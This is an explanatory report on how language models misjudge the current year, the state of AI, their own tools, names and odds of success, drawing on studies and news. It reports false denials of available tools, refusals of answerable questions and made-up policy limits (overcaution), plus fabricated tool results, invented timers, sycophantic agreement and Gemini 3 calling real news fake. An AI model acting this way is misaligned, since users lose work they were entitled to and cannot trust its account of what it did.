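Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 gave no consistent answer for the current year. The smaller version's answers across the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigned a probability of about 6% to the years it named. After fine-tuning on example answers, it gave 2023 every time, with a probability of about 60%. The later stages of post-training barely changed the year.

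To see what fine-tuning had contributed, the researchers repeated it with altered data. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave a consistent year, but the year was 2021 and the probability fell to 19%. In eight other versions, they shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, and the stated year moved by the same amount, give or take a year. So practice in answering questions is enough to make a model settle on one year, and the dates in the example answers largely determine which one.

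Reusing old example answers in training could teach a model released in 2026 that the year is 2024, just as it can pass on the "As an AI language model" disclaimer.

The two kinds of year also seem to work differently inside the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that carries information about the associative year. When they ran the model on a sentence about one year and replaced the value along that direction with the value from a sentence about another year, the predicted verb changed to suit the second year. Replacing the value along a random direction had no such effect.

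To study the stated year, the researchers switched off small parts of the network in turn and measured how much the answer changed. Different parts mattered for "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", and no pattern held across the different wordings. They conclude that the stated year has no consistent mechanism of its own and doesn't use the one behind verb tense. This half of the evidence is weaker because they searched for a single direction only in the associative task. Their attempts to change the year are better evidence that the stated year and verb tense have separate mechanisms.

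### Attempts to change the year

If a model had one internal date, changing it would change both the stated year and the verb tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

The simplest method was a system prompt reading "The current year is", followed by a target year. The researchers tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250 on two models, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one that had seen a dated system prompt throughout fine-tuning. The second method used the eight models fine-tuned on shifted years. The third was weight editing, which alters a small part of the weights to change a specific fact or association. They made one set of edits aimed at the stated year and another aimed at the link between years and tenses, each with the same eight target years.

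| Method | Stated year equals target | Associative year equals target |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% of 351 | 1.4% of 351 |
| System prompt, fine-tuned with dated prompts | 94.6% of 351 | 1.7% of 351 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at the associative year | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

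The stated year was easy to change, especially when fine-tuning had taught the model to take the year from its system prompt. The associative year hardly moved, staying between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said. Editing the year-tense link moved the associative year to within six years of every target, but a model edited this way still gave the year as 2022 or 2023 when asked.

The 1.7% figure probably makes prompting look worse than it would be in practice. Most of the 351 targets are decades or centuries away from the model's cutoff, while a deployed model only needs to move forward by a year or two. With 2029 in the prompt, the associative year did become 2029, but the tense probabilities still fit poorly. On a measure of how closely they matched a clean switch at the target year, where 0 is a perfect match, the prompted model scored 0.91 for 2029, compared with 0.09 for the weight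 edit. Fine-tuning on shifted years also did better at short range. It brought the associative year to 2040 for a target of 2041, but only to 2022 for a target of 2223.

The prompting results for larger models are mixed. The researchers repeated that test on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and on models of up to 27 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The largest Qwen model stated the target year every time, and its verb tenses matched that year for 53.3% of targets, the best result of any model. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model also stated every year correctly, but its tenses matched for only 1.1% of targets. One small Gemma model did better on tense (39.9%) than on the stated year (23.1%), the reverse of the usual pattern.

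All of these models are much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, and only the smallest OLMo 2 went through all three methods. Frontier models get far more post-training, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may be better at working out what follows from a date in the prompt. Outside researchers can't edit frontier models' weights to check. Van Adrichem and colleagues also did not test whether verb tense is linked to self-knowledge, that is, whether a model that continues "In 2026 there" with "will" also treats the AI limits of 2023 as current. Still, putting the date in the system prompt is a common remedy, and their results make it risky to assume that a model that can repeat the date also takes it into account.

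### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A well-known case involved a much larger model, Google's Gemini 3. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried it a day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model insisted that the year was 2024, the year its pretraining data ended. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, it called them fakes and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation. In a post on X, which van Adrichem and colleagues cite, Karpathy wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

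Karpathy then realized that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once it could search, the model looked up the headlines, accepted that it was 2025 and apologized. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* gives much the same account, but both reports retell his thread, so the evidence is one person's experience with one model.

Other users reported similar errors in Google's models. In the developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, it apologized, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. In September 2025, Willison reported that Google's image model Nano Banana placed December 2024 in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. If the documentation is right, the training data included newer text, so the error must have another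 cause, possibly a large share of older text or old dates in the fine-tuning examples.

Models may argue that accounts of recent events are fake because their training text contains no real ones. In text written before the end of 2024, any passage set in November 2025 is a forecast, a plan or fiction. A model trained on that text has seen many invented accounts of late 2025, so a real one in its context looks more like fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports a case that fits this explanation. A newsletter writer asked Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. In its reasoning, which Google shows to users in lightly summarized form, the model described the piece as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025.

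Search did not remove the problem completely. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post from February, reports several queries to Gemini 3 Pro with search available. In one of them, the context gave the date as 12 February 2026, and Gemini took that date as further evidence that it was being tested. It could read and repeat the date but still continued as if the real present were earlier. This closely resembles the split between the stated and associative years in OLMo 2, but nobody outside Google can examine Gemini's weights to check whether the cause is the same.

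The blogger asked Gemini which language models were at the frontier. The search results mentioned GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, and Gemini's reasoning classed both as speculative "future" models, although the blogger was already using GPT-5.2 at work. A model that reasons this way can read accurate, current pages about AI and still keep its outdated picture of the field, because it treats the new information as fiction.

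*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main drawback was the effort spent treating the present as an elaborate hypothetical. In a comment on the post, a reader proposes telling models during training that people will use them months after their knowledge ends, and that search results will then contain surprises. This advice doesn't depend on the exact date, so a developer could write it before the model is finished and it would still be true a year after release.

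## How quickly a statement about AI limits goes out of date

People use language models long after training ends, so the limits described in a model's training data may no longer apply. It is hard to tell which ones are out of date, because some limits last for many years and others end suddenly.

### Three kinds of limit

How a limit ends depends largely on its cause. A structural limit comes from how developers build and run language models. A product-dependent limit comes from the tools, memory and settings around the model. A performance limit is a kind of problem the model can attempt but usually gets wrong.

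| Kind of limit | Example | What ends it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | "My weights don't learn from this chat" | A different way of running models | Still true |
| Product-dependent | "I can't search the web" | An update or a changed setting | False wherever search is on |
| Performance | "I can't work out an unfamiliar game without instructions" | Usually a stronger model | False of the best model on one major test |

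The structural example is an old limit that still holds. "I can't remember our earlier chats" sounds like the same limit, but whether it is true depends on the product. It is false in any app that saves notes from one conversation and puts them in the context of the next. A model that learned both sentences from one old web page can't tell from their wording that only one may be out of date.

Limits that depend on the product can also look like weaknesses of the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled OpenAI, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level. When OpenAI ran Sol in a harness that kept its earlier reasoning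 and used compaction, which condenses long sessions to fit in the context, Sol solved all six levels.

A newer model soon did far better in ARC Prize's own harness too. According to ARC Prize's revised paper on the benchmark, the best frontier score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new flagship in the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. Claude Opus 5's training data ended in May, so it could have included the March figure but not the September one.

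Astra also scored 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context. Many reports compare that figure with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Part of the gap therefore came from software rather than the model. With OpenAI's features on and reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best Standard result.

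A new model generation can also bring back an old weakness. In November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a difficulty he had thought was over. This is one commentator's judgment, but a model still can't safely assume that every performance limit in its training text has since weakened.

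### The age of a self-description

If a model's picture of AI comes from its training text, the age of that picture is a sum:

age = age of the text at the cutoff + time from cutoff to release + time in service

Suppose the text is 18 months old on average at the cutoff, the developer releases the model 2 months later, and a user asks about its abilities 6 months after that. The text is then 18 + 2 + 6 = 26 months old on average. The 18 months is an assumption, though the early effective cutoffs that Cheng and colleagues found make it plausible. It is also the largest part of the sum, and releasing the model on the day of its cutoff would reduce the total by only 2 months.

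One way to convert this age into a difference in ability is to use the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. METR times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length, in human time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. If horizons double every d months, current frontier systems have horizons 2^(A/d) times as long as those of the systems described in text that is A months old.

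| Moment in the illustration | Age of text | Factor if horizons double every 7 months | Factor if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 18 months | 6 | 23 |
| Release | 20 months | 7 | 32 |
| Six months after release | 26 months | 13 | 90 |

The factors of 13 and 90 compare the text with the newest AI systems at the time of the question. The model itself stopped improving at release, except for gains from a better harness. If it was a frontier model at release, its own horizon is about 7 or 32 times longer than those in the text. Time in service therefore adds more error to a model's picture of AI in general, and of the product around it, than to its estimate of its own skill.

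### How well the pace is known

The seven-month figure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covers frontier models since 2019 and notes that growth may have sped up in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of four months for this possible faster growth. METR (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the full series but only 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, the factor for 26 months would be over 400, so the result depends heavily on the period chosen.

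AI limits get harder to measure as models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added this warning in May 2026, along with its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and METR had done so for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, suggests that the growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts that METR had left out. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The age calculation uses only the doubling time, and a 10% error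 in a seven-month doubling time would still leave the factor between about 10 and 18. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the doubling time.

However, a system with a horizon 13 times shorter is not necessarily 13 times less able. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

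The Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score from the research organization Epoch AI, offers a rough check on the recent pace. Epoch estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. The rule was fitted to METR's own models, so this is not independent evidence, but it favors a doubling time of four months over seven for text written recently.

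The pace of progress may also be changing. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the result. On Anthropic's own index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If the speedup is real, a model that learned the correct rate of progress from text written in early 2025 would now underestimate it.

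A performance limit in mathematics can almost disappear in little more than a year. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) tracks scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of math problems. The best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026.

The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4. It had 50 problems at launch and has 43 after an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems overall. Those errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, a score of 5% on the full set would be only about 9% on the solvable problems.

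### From a benchmark gain to a particular limit

A model can't infer from a higher average which of its old limits have ended. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An old statement that AI couldn't do one of the tasks it always failed was still true, even though the horizon had grown many times over.

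Differences between kinds of work are larger still. METR has found similar growth rates in several fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Their success rate across all research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, though some of that rise may reflect changes in what employees chose to delegate.

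Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and math, so a statement about AI limits in those fields probably goes out of date sooner than one about limits of judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers both kinds of task, and Newsroom America summarizes the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so this limit is weakening too.

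A benchmark result also depends on the benchmark's conditions. Astra's 62.7% run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098, and ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. The result disproves the claim that AI can't work out an unfamiliar game, but it provides little evidence about whether Astra can take over a badly documented project at a company.

Reliability improves later than best performance, and METR's method makes it possible to estimate how much later. METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve amounts to

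odds of success = (h / t)^b

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 50% estimate was at least 16 hours, and Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. Taking 16 hours as the value of h, a task a quarter as long has odds of 4 to 1, which makes b equal to 1. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the task would have to be 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 10 minutes.

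If horizons double every four months and b stays the same, the best models would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time in eight months, but they would need roughly another year and a half to reach 99%. This illustration extends the curve well beyond the data. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects them to follow a similar trend.

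Naam finds a much larger gap in companies' own data. On his reading, AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he adjusts for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He takes this as proof that the benchmark charts mislead. Part of the difference comes from how people define task length, because METR times newcomers to a project, who may need up to ten times as long as an expert. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with complete instructions and results that software can score.

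TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. An agent at OpenAI that still said "I can't do a three-hour research task" in October would have been out of date, but it would have been wrong more often than not if it had promised to finish such a task.

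## Errors about tools, features and model versions

Whether an agent can finish a three-hour research task is a matter of probability. Whether it has a web search tool is usually a yes-or-no question that the product's settings answer, and models still get it wrong. Suppose a developer adds web search to a chat app on Monday, and on Tuesday a user asks for tonight's train times:

1. The harness assembles the context: the system prompt, a description of the search tool (its name, its purpose and how to call it) and the user's message.
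2. The model continues this text. It may begin with a call to the tool, in a format the harness recognizes, or with a sentence such as "I don't have access to live information."
3. If the model writes a call, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model answers from them.
4. If the model writes the sentence, the harness shows it to the user without comparing it with the list of tools.

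At the second step, fine-tuning on answers from before the app had search makes the disclaimer likely whenever someone asks for live information, while the tool's description makes a call likely. In an invented example, without the description the disclaimer is 20 times as likely as a call, and the description multiplies the odds of a call by 100. A call is then five times as likely as the disclaimer, so the model still denies having search in one conversation out of six. Chat apps usually choose among likely continuations at random, so a user could get a search in the morning and a denial in the afternoon even though nothing in the app had changed. The denial then stays in the context, which probably makes a second one more likely.

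An app may run its image generator or memory through separate software without mentioning either in the model's context, so the model has to rely on its training to judge whether it has them. Other harnesses load tool descriptions on demand. Tool search, now available for Claude models in Foundry, can keep a tool's description out of the context until the model looks for it. This saves space, but a model that has learned it can't do something has little reason to look for a tool that does it, unless the developer has told it to check before declining.

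### Denials of web access

Users have described this kind of denial on OpenAI's forum. In the thread *Chatgpt4 cannot access the Internet*, ChatGPT told a user that it couldn't open websites. The user replied that it had done this many times before and ordered it to proceed, but got the same answer. A user in *ChatGPT internet access issues* reports that ChatGPT claimed it could never reach the internet in real time, then ran several searches in a row after the user scolded it. Banks, in *Issues with ChatGPT Search Functionality*, describes a session with search turned on in which ChatGPT denied that it could search, then did so after repeated prompts.

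The on-and-off pattern fits a competition between habit and description, but these are anecdotes from a few annoyed users. People seldom post about a search that worked, so the threads can't be used to estimate how often the denials occur. They are also evidence only of denials about web access. Similar denials about file handling, image generation and memory would be unsurprising, since developers added those features to assistants in much the same way.

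The threads that name a version mention GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are older models by now. OpenAI's help page on web search still lists steps for when ChatGPT "says it cannot search the web", so the problem has not gone away entirely. Most of the steps are for checking whether search really is unavailable, for example because the user has reached a plan's usage limit. The first step, starting a new conversation, would also remove an earlier denial from the context.

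Administrators control search in ChatGPT's company workspaces, as they do on Claude's team plans. According to OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT can't search while the setting is off, even if the user asks it to or selects search manually. So when ChatGPT says it can't search, the user may not be able to tell whether that is true.

### When a tool makes a model deny what it knows

A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how often models ignore a tool they have. For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, each with one tool. In each pair, one question needed the tool (for example, what the weather is in Paris now), and the other needed only general knowledge of the same subject (for example, which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather).

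When the question needed the tool, four of the six models called it in at least 98% of trials. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, called it in 94.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 85.8%. The remaining trials weren't necessarily denials, since the model could have answered from memory. A clear description of a single tool is therefore usually enough to overcome any tendency these models have to deny having it. Real assistants often have dozens of tools, and the experiment doesn't show how well descriptions work in that setting.

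The general-knowledge questions gave a stranger result. The researchers asked them once with no tool and once with the unneeded tool available:

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Called the unneeded tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
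| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Across all six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Llama often made a pointless tool call, while Flash-Lite mostly declined to answer. Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available.

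Outdated training text can't be the main cause of this false denial, because the same weights answered correctly when the tool was absent. Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. A short instruction saying otherwise restored most of the lost answers, which supports their explanation. They also note that BFCL, a common test of tool use, gives a model credit for declining an irrelevant tool whether or not it could have answered directly. Training toward such a score might encourage the habit, although they didn't test this.

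A successful tool call earlier in the conversation doesn't reliably prevent a denial either. When the conversation already contained one, models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost, but they also lost 232 that they had previously got right. The user who reminded ChatGPT of its earlier browsing still had a reasonable argument.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, each question ran once per condition, and a Gemini model judged the answers. Newer flagship models may do better. Still, a denial that first appears after a developer adds a tool can look like an old belief when it is actually a reaction to the tool's description. Removing the tool and asking again would help distinguish the two.

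### Claims to tools that are missing

A model can falsely claim to have used a tool it doesn't have. Suppose the context lists no browser, but the training data contains many exchanges in which an assistant opens a page and reports what it found. The model writes a similar report without making any call, and the harness shows it to the user.

Withdrawn features make this error more likely. Paying ChatGPT users could browse the web until July 2023, when OpenAI removed the feature because people were using it to get around paywalls, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is allowed to browse the internet once again*. It returned in late September, again for paying customers first (Fortune, 2023). For them, "ChatGPT can browse the web" was true, false and true again within about three months, while it stayed false for free users until they later got the feature. A later model trained on web pages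 from that summer could have learned either answer, and many such pages would not include the version or subscription they applied to.

ChatGPT used clues in web addresses to produce the convincing accounts of unopened pages that Willison described. In one example, he asked for the processors listed on a Microsoft page whose address contained the words "supported intel processors". The model could already name many Intel processors, so its list looked as if it came from the page.

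*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) measured how often models detect that a tool they need is unavailable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 70% of cases, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 36% and GPT-4o in about 6%. The smallest and largest Llama models both scored about 2%, so larger models did not always do better. These models are now at least two years old, so the figures are best read as a measure of how bad the problem was at the time.

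A more recent paper, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026), tested tools that are present but fail. The experiment forced a tool call and made the result unusable. In 14.10% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not returned or declined by citing a policy or limit that it had made up. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a redacted, corrupted or empty value. Because an invented limit does not come from an outdated fact, a model may falsely deny its own abilities for reasons unrelated to its training date.

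A model's false claim about a feature can lead later models to wrongly deny having it. ChatGPT's voice mode gave a content creator who goes by Husk a made-up time for a one-mile run. When he tried the supposed timer again, he got seven minutes and forty-two seconds, although he had never left his chair, The Mary Sue reports. According to Fanpage.it's *Il creator Husk sta già stressando il nuovo modello vocale di OpenAI*, Altman said it would probably take another year before something like this worked well. If OpenAI does add a timer, later models trained on coverage from 2026 could deny having one.

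### Why models get their own names wrong

A model can hardly learn its name from pretraining text that is older than the model. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026), a list of release dates and training cutoffs, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of February 2026. Google released Gemini 3 between those dates, so text from before the cutoff could not have described even the model's immediate predecessor.

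The name therefore has to come from post-training or the system prompt. To teach it in post-training, the developer has to choose the name in time and remove the old one from any example answers it reuses. Version names also tend to differ by a single digit, so a model that has seen "GPT-5" in thousands of documents and "GPT-5.5" in a small set of training examples could easily drop the ".5".

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models with 77 questions about identity, some of them in a language other than the developer's own. Seven models (26%) misidentified themselves, most often by naming the wrong creator. The researchers stopped questioning a model after its first error, so 26% is the share of models that made at least one error. The share of wrong answers could be much lower. *Just Ask* (2026) found that a similar share of newer models,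 11 of 41, claimed the wrong developer, though the two studies used different models and questions.

Most of these errors are not stale in the strict sense of having once been true. When asked in Chinese, Google's chatbot Bard said that Baidu had developed it, which was never true of any Google model. GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3 is closer to a stale error, because the name did fit an earlier OpenAI model.

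Li and colleagues compared the confused models' writing statistically, found large differences between models, and concluded that the models were hallucinating and were not relabeled copies of one another. The differences do seem to rule out copies, but they don't rule out training on another chatbot's answers, which could pass on a name without making two models write alike. One of their examples suggests that a developer can easily fix the problem. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had once given a user a link to OpenAI's site when asked for its own, but by the time of the study it answered every identity question with the same correct introduction.

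### Routing and mid-conversation switches

In many products, no single model name stays correct for long. In April 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024 because it still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era (Willison, 2026). In July, OpenAI replaced that model with GPT-Live-1, which talks to the user and routes some questions to a text model (Axios, *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*, 2026). The text model at launch was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI planned to keep replacing it with newer ones, according to the announcement quoted in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (Willison, 2026).

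On 13 September, Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode identified its underlying model as GPT-6 and called it "pretty much" the smartest one available. It then insisted that "seventeen" contains three e's, though it has four. According to *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), an OpenAI employee replied on X that the voice mode still ran on GPT-Live-1. GPT-Live-1 could have delegated the question to a stronger model but hadn't. When Husk asked why it would not delegate after a user objected to its answer, the employee conceded that this was a good point.

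The case rests on one video and one reply. It also fits stale self-knowledge poorly, because the model claimed to be newer than it was. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 about two months before GPT-6, so the name GPT-6 may well have come from the context, perhaps from an instruction about the background model or from Husk himself. If the app had delegated the question to GPT-6, the name would have been roughly right for that answer but wrong for the small talk around it. *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced further changes to the voice mode ten days after the video, so what Husk's viewers learned about its behavior may soon have been out of date.

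A new model can also repeat outdated statements when it takes over in the middle of a conversation, as happened when OpenAI retired GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 had correctly given its name, that answer stays in the context and looks like the new model's own, so repeating it would be consistent with the conversation. The new model could also repeat an outdated "I can't open that kind of file". Even a model with current weights could make these errors, because the outdated statements are in the conversation.

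Web search doesn't guarantee a correct name either. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can all search the web, but only ChatGPT answered correctly in the Tom's Guide test. Claude named Opus 5 as the newest flagship but also mentioned Fable 5.1, so part of its error may depend on what "flagship" means. This informal test by a journalist shows that the mistake happens, but not how often.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

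In 2024, Laine and colleagues published a broader test of what models know about themselves. Their Situational Awareness Dataset has seven task categories and more than 13,000 questions, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Some questions ask for a model's name, its number of parameters, how software connects to it and how its developer trained it. *AI Awareness* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models at the time, reached only about two-thirds of the maximum score.

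Researchers still disagree about what such a score means. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, notes that scores on the dataset rise with scores on MMLU, the general exam, so a higher score may partly reflect general ability. The review rates the later evidence on situational awareness as mixed. Some studies from 2024 and 2025 found that models can describe their training or recognize when someone is testing them, but they may do this by remembering public benchmarks or repeating learned phrases. In another 2025 study, models failed the situational awareness tasks.

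A fixed question set has a further weakness in testing for errors about tools, because the correct answers can change after a model's release. Researchers can record a model's parameter count once, since it stays the same. To test whether a model knows that it can search the web, they would have to compare its answer with the product's live settings.

### Costs to users

The most direct harm of a false denial is that the user goes without the work the tool would have done. The users on OpenAI's forum suspected that ChatGPT was wrong, but someone who believes the denial stops using the feature and sees nothing to complain about, so complaints probably understate this harm.

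Wrong model names can mislead people about products. A viewer who believed the voice mode would have blamed GPT-6 for the spelling failure, though GPT-6 apparently had no part in it. A wrong name can also damage trust in the model's other answers. Li and colleagues surveyed 208 people, who said they would lose more trust in a model over an identity error than over a logical error or an inconsistent answer, especially for education and professional work. They were judging described scenarios, so they may react less strongly in actual use.

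Arguing with a model is an unreliable way to find out what it can do. Insisting worked for Banks, but a model may also agree when the user is wrong. Husk told ChatGPT that he had turned on an ugly face-morphing filter, and it agreed that he looked ugly, although he had no filter on. If a workspace administrator has disabled search, a user who insists that it is available might get an invented search result for the same reason. A working link to a page newer than the model's training data is much better evidence that a search took place.

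## How well models predict their own success and speed

A developer about to give an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) a bug to fix may want to know how likely the agent is to succeed and how long it will take. Researchers have asked models for both estimates, and most were too high.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's estimates of its own success can be good in two ways. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match the results. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 tasks a 70% chance, it passes about 70 of them. Discrimination means that the model gives higher estimates to tasks it will pass than to tasks it will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passed task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is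 perfect.

Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks and pass five:

| | Estimate for the five it passes | Estimate for the five it fails | Average estimate | Success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 90% | 50% | 1 |

Model A is calibrated, but its estimates don't help developers choose which tasks to give it. Model B overestimates its success by 40 percentage points, but a developer who knew this could get perfect results by giving it only tasks where its estimate is above 90%.

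A model can also lack both. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a 64-task check in which a small Qwen model, acting as an agent in simulated household tasks, estimated its chance of success at exactly 50% before each task. It completed about 20% of tasks in the main test.

A model's poor calibration is easier to fix than its difficulty telling successes from failures, because anyone with a record of past results can lower its estimates by the right amount. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of whether its bug fixes worked, which reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it could not improve the AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate successful fixes from failed ones. The AUROC was 0.58, barely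 better than guessing.

### Predictions before the first attempt

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence by the probability a model gave to each answer letter, rather than asking it to state its confidence in words.

They then trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would get a question right. The training data recorded which questions the model had answered correctly. The ability to predict success partly carried over from trivia to math and code, though the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

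A model trained this way might only learn which questions are hard in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so each had learned something specific to itself. But the models learned this from measurements of their own performance, which an assistant usually doesn't have when a user asks how likely it is to succeed.

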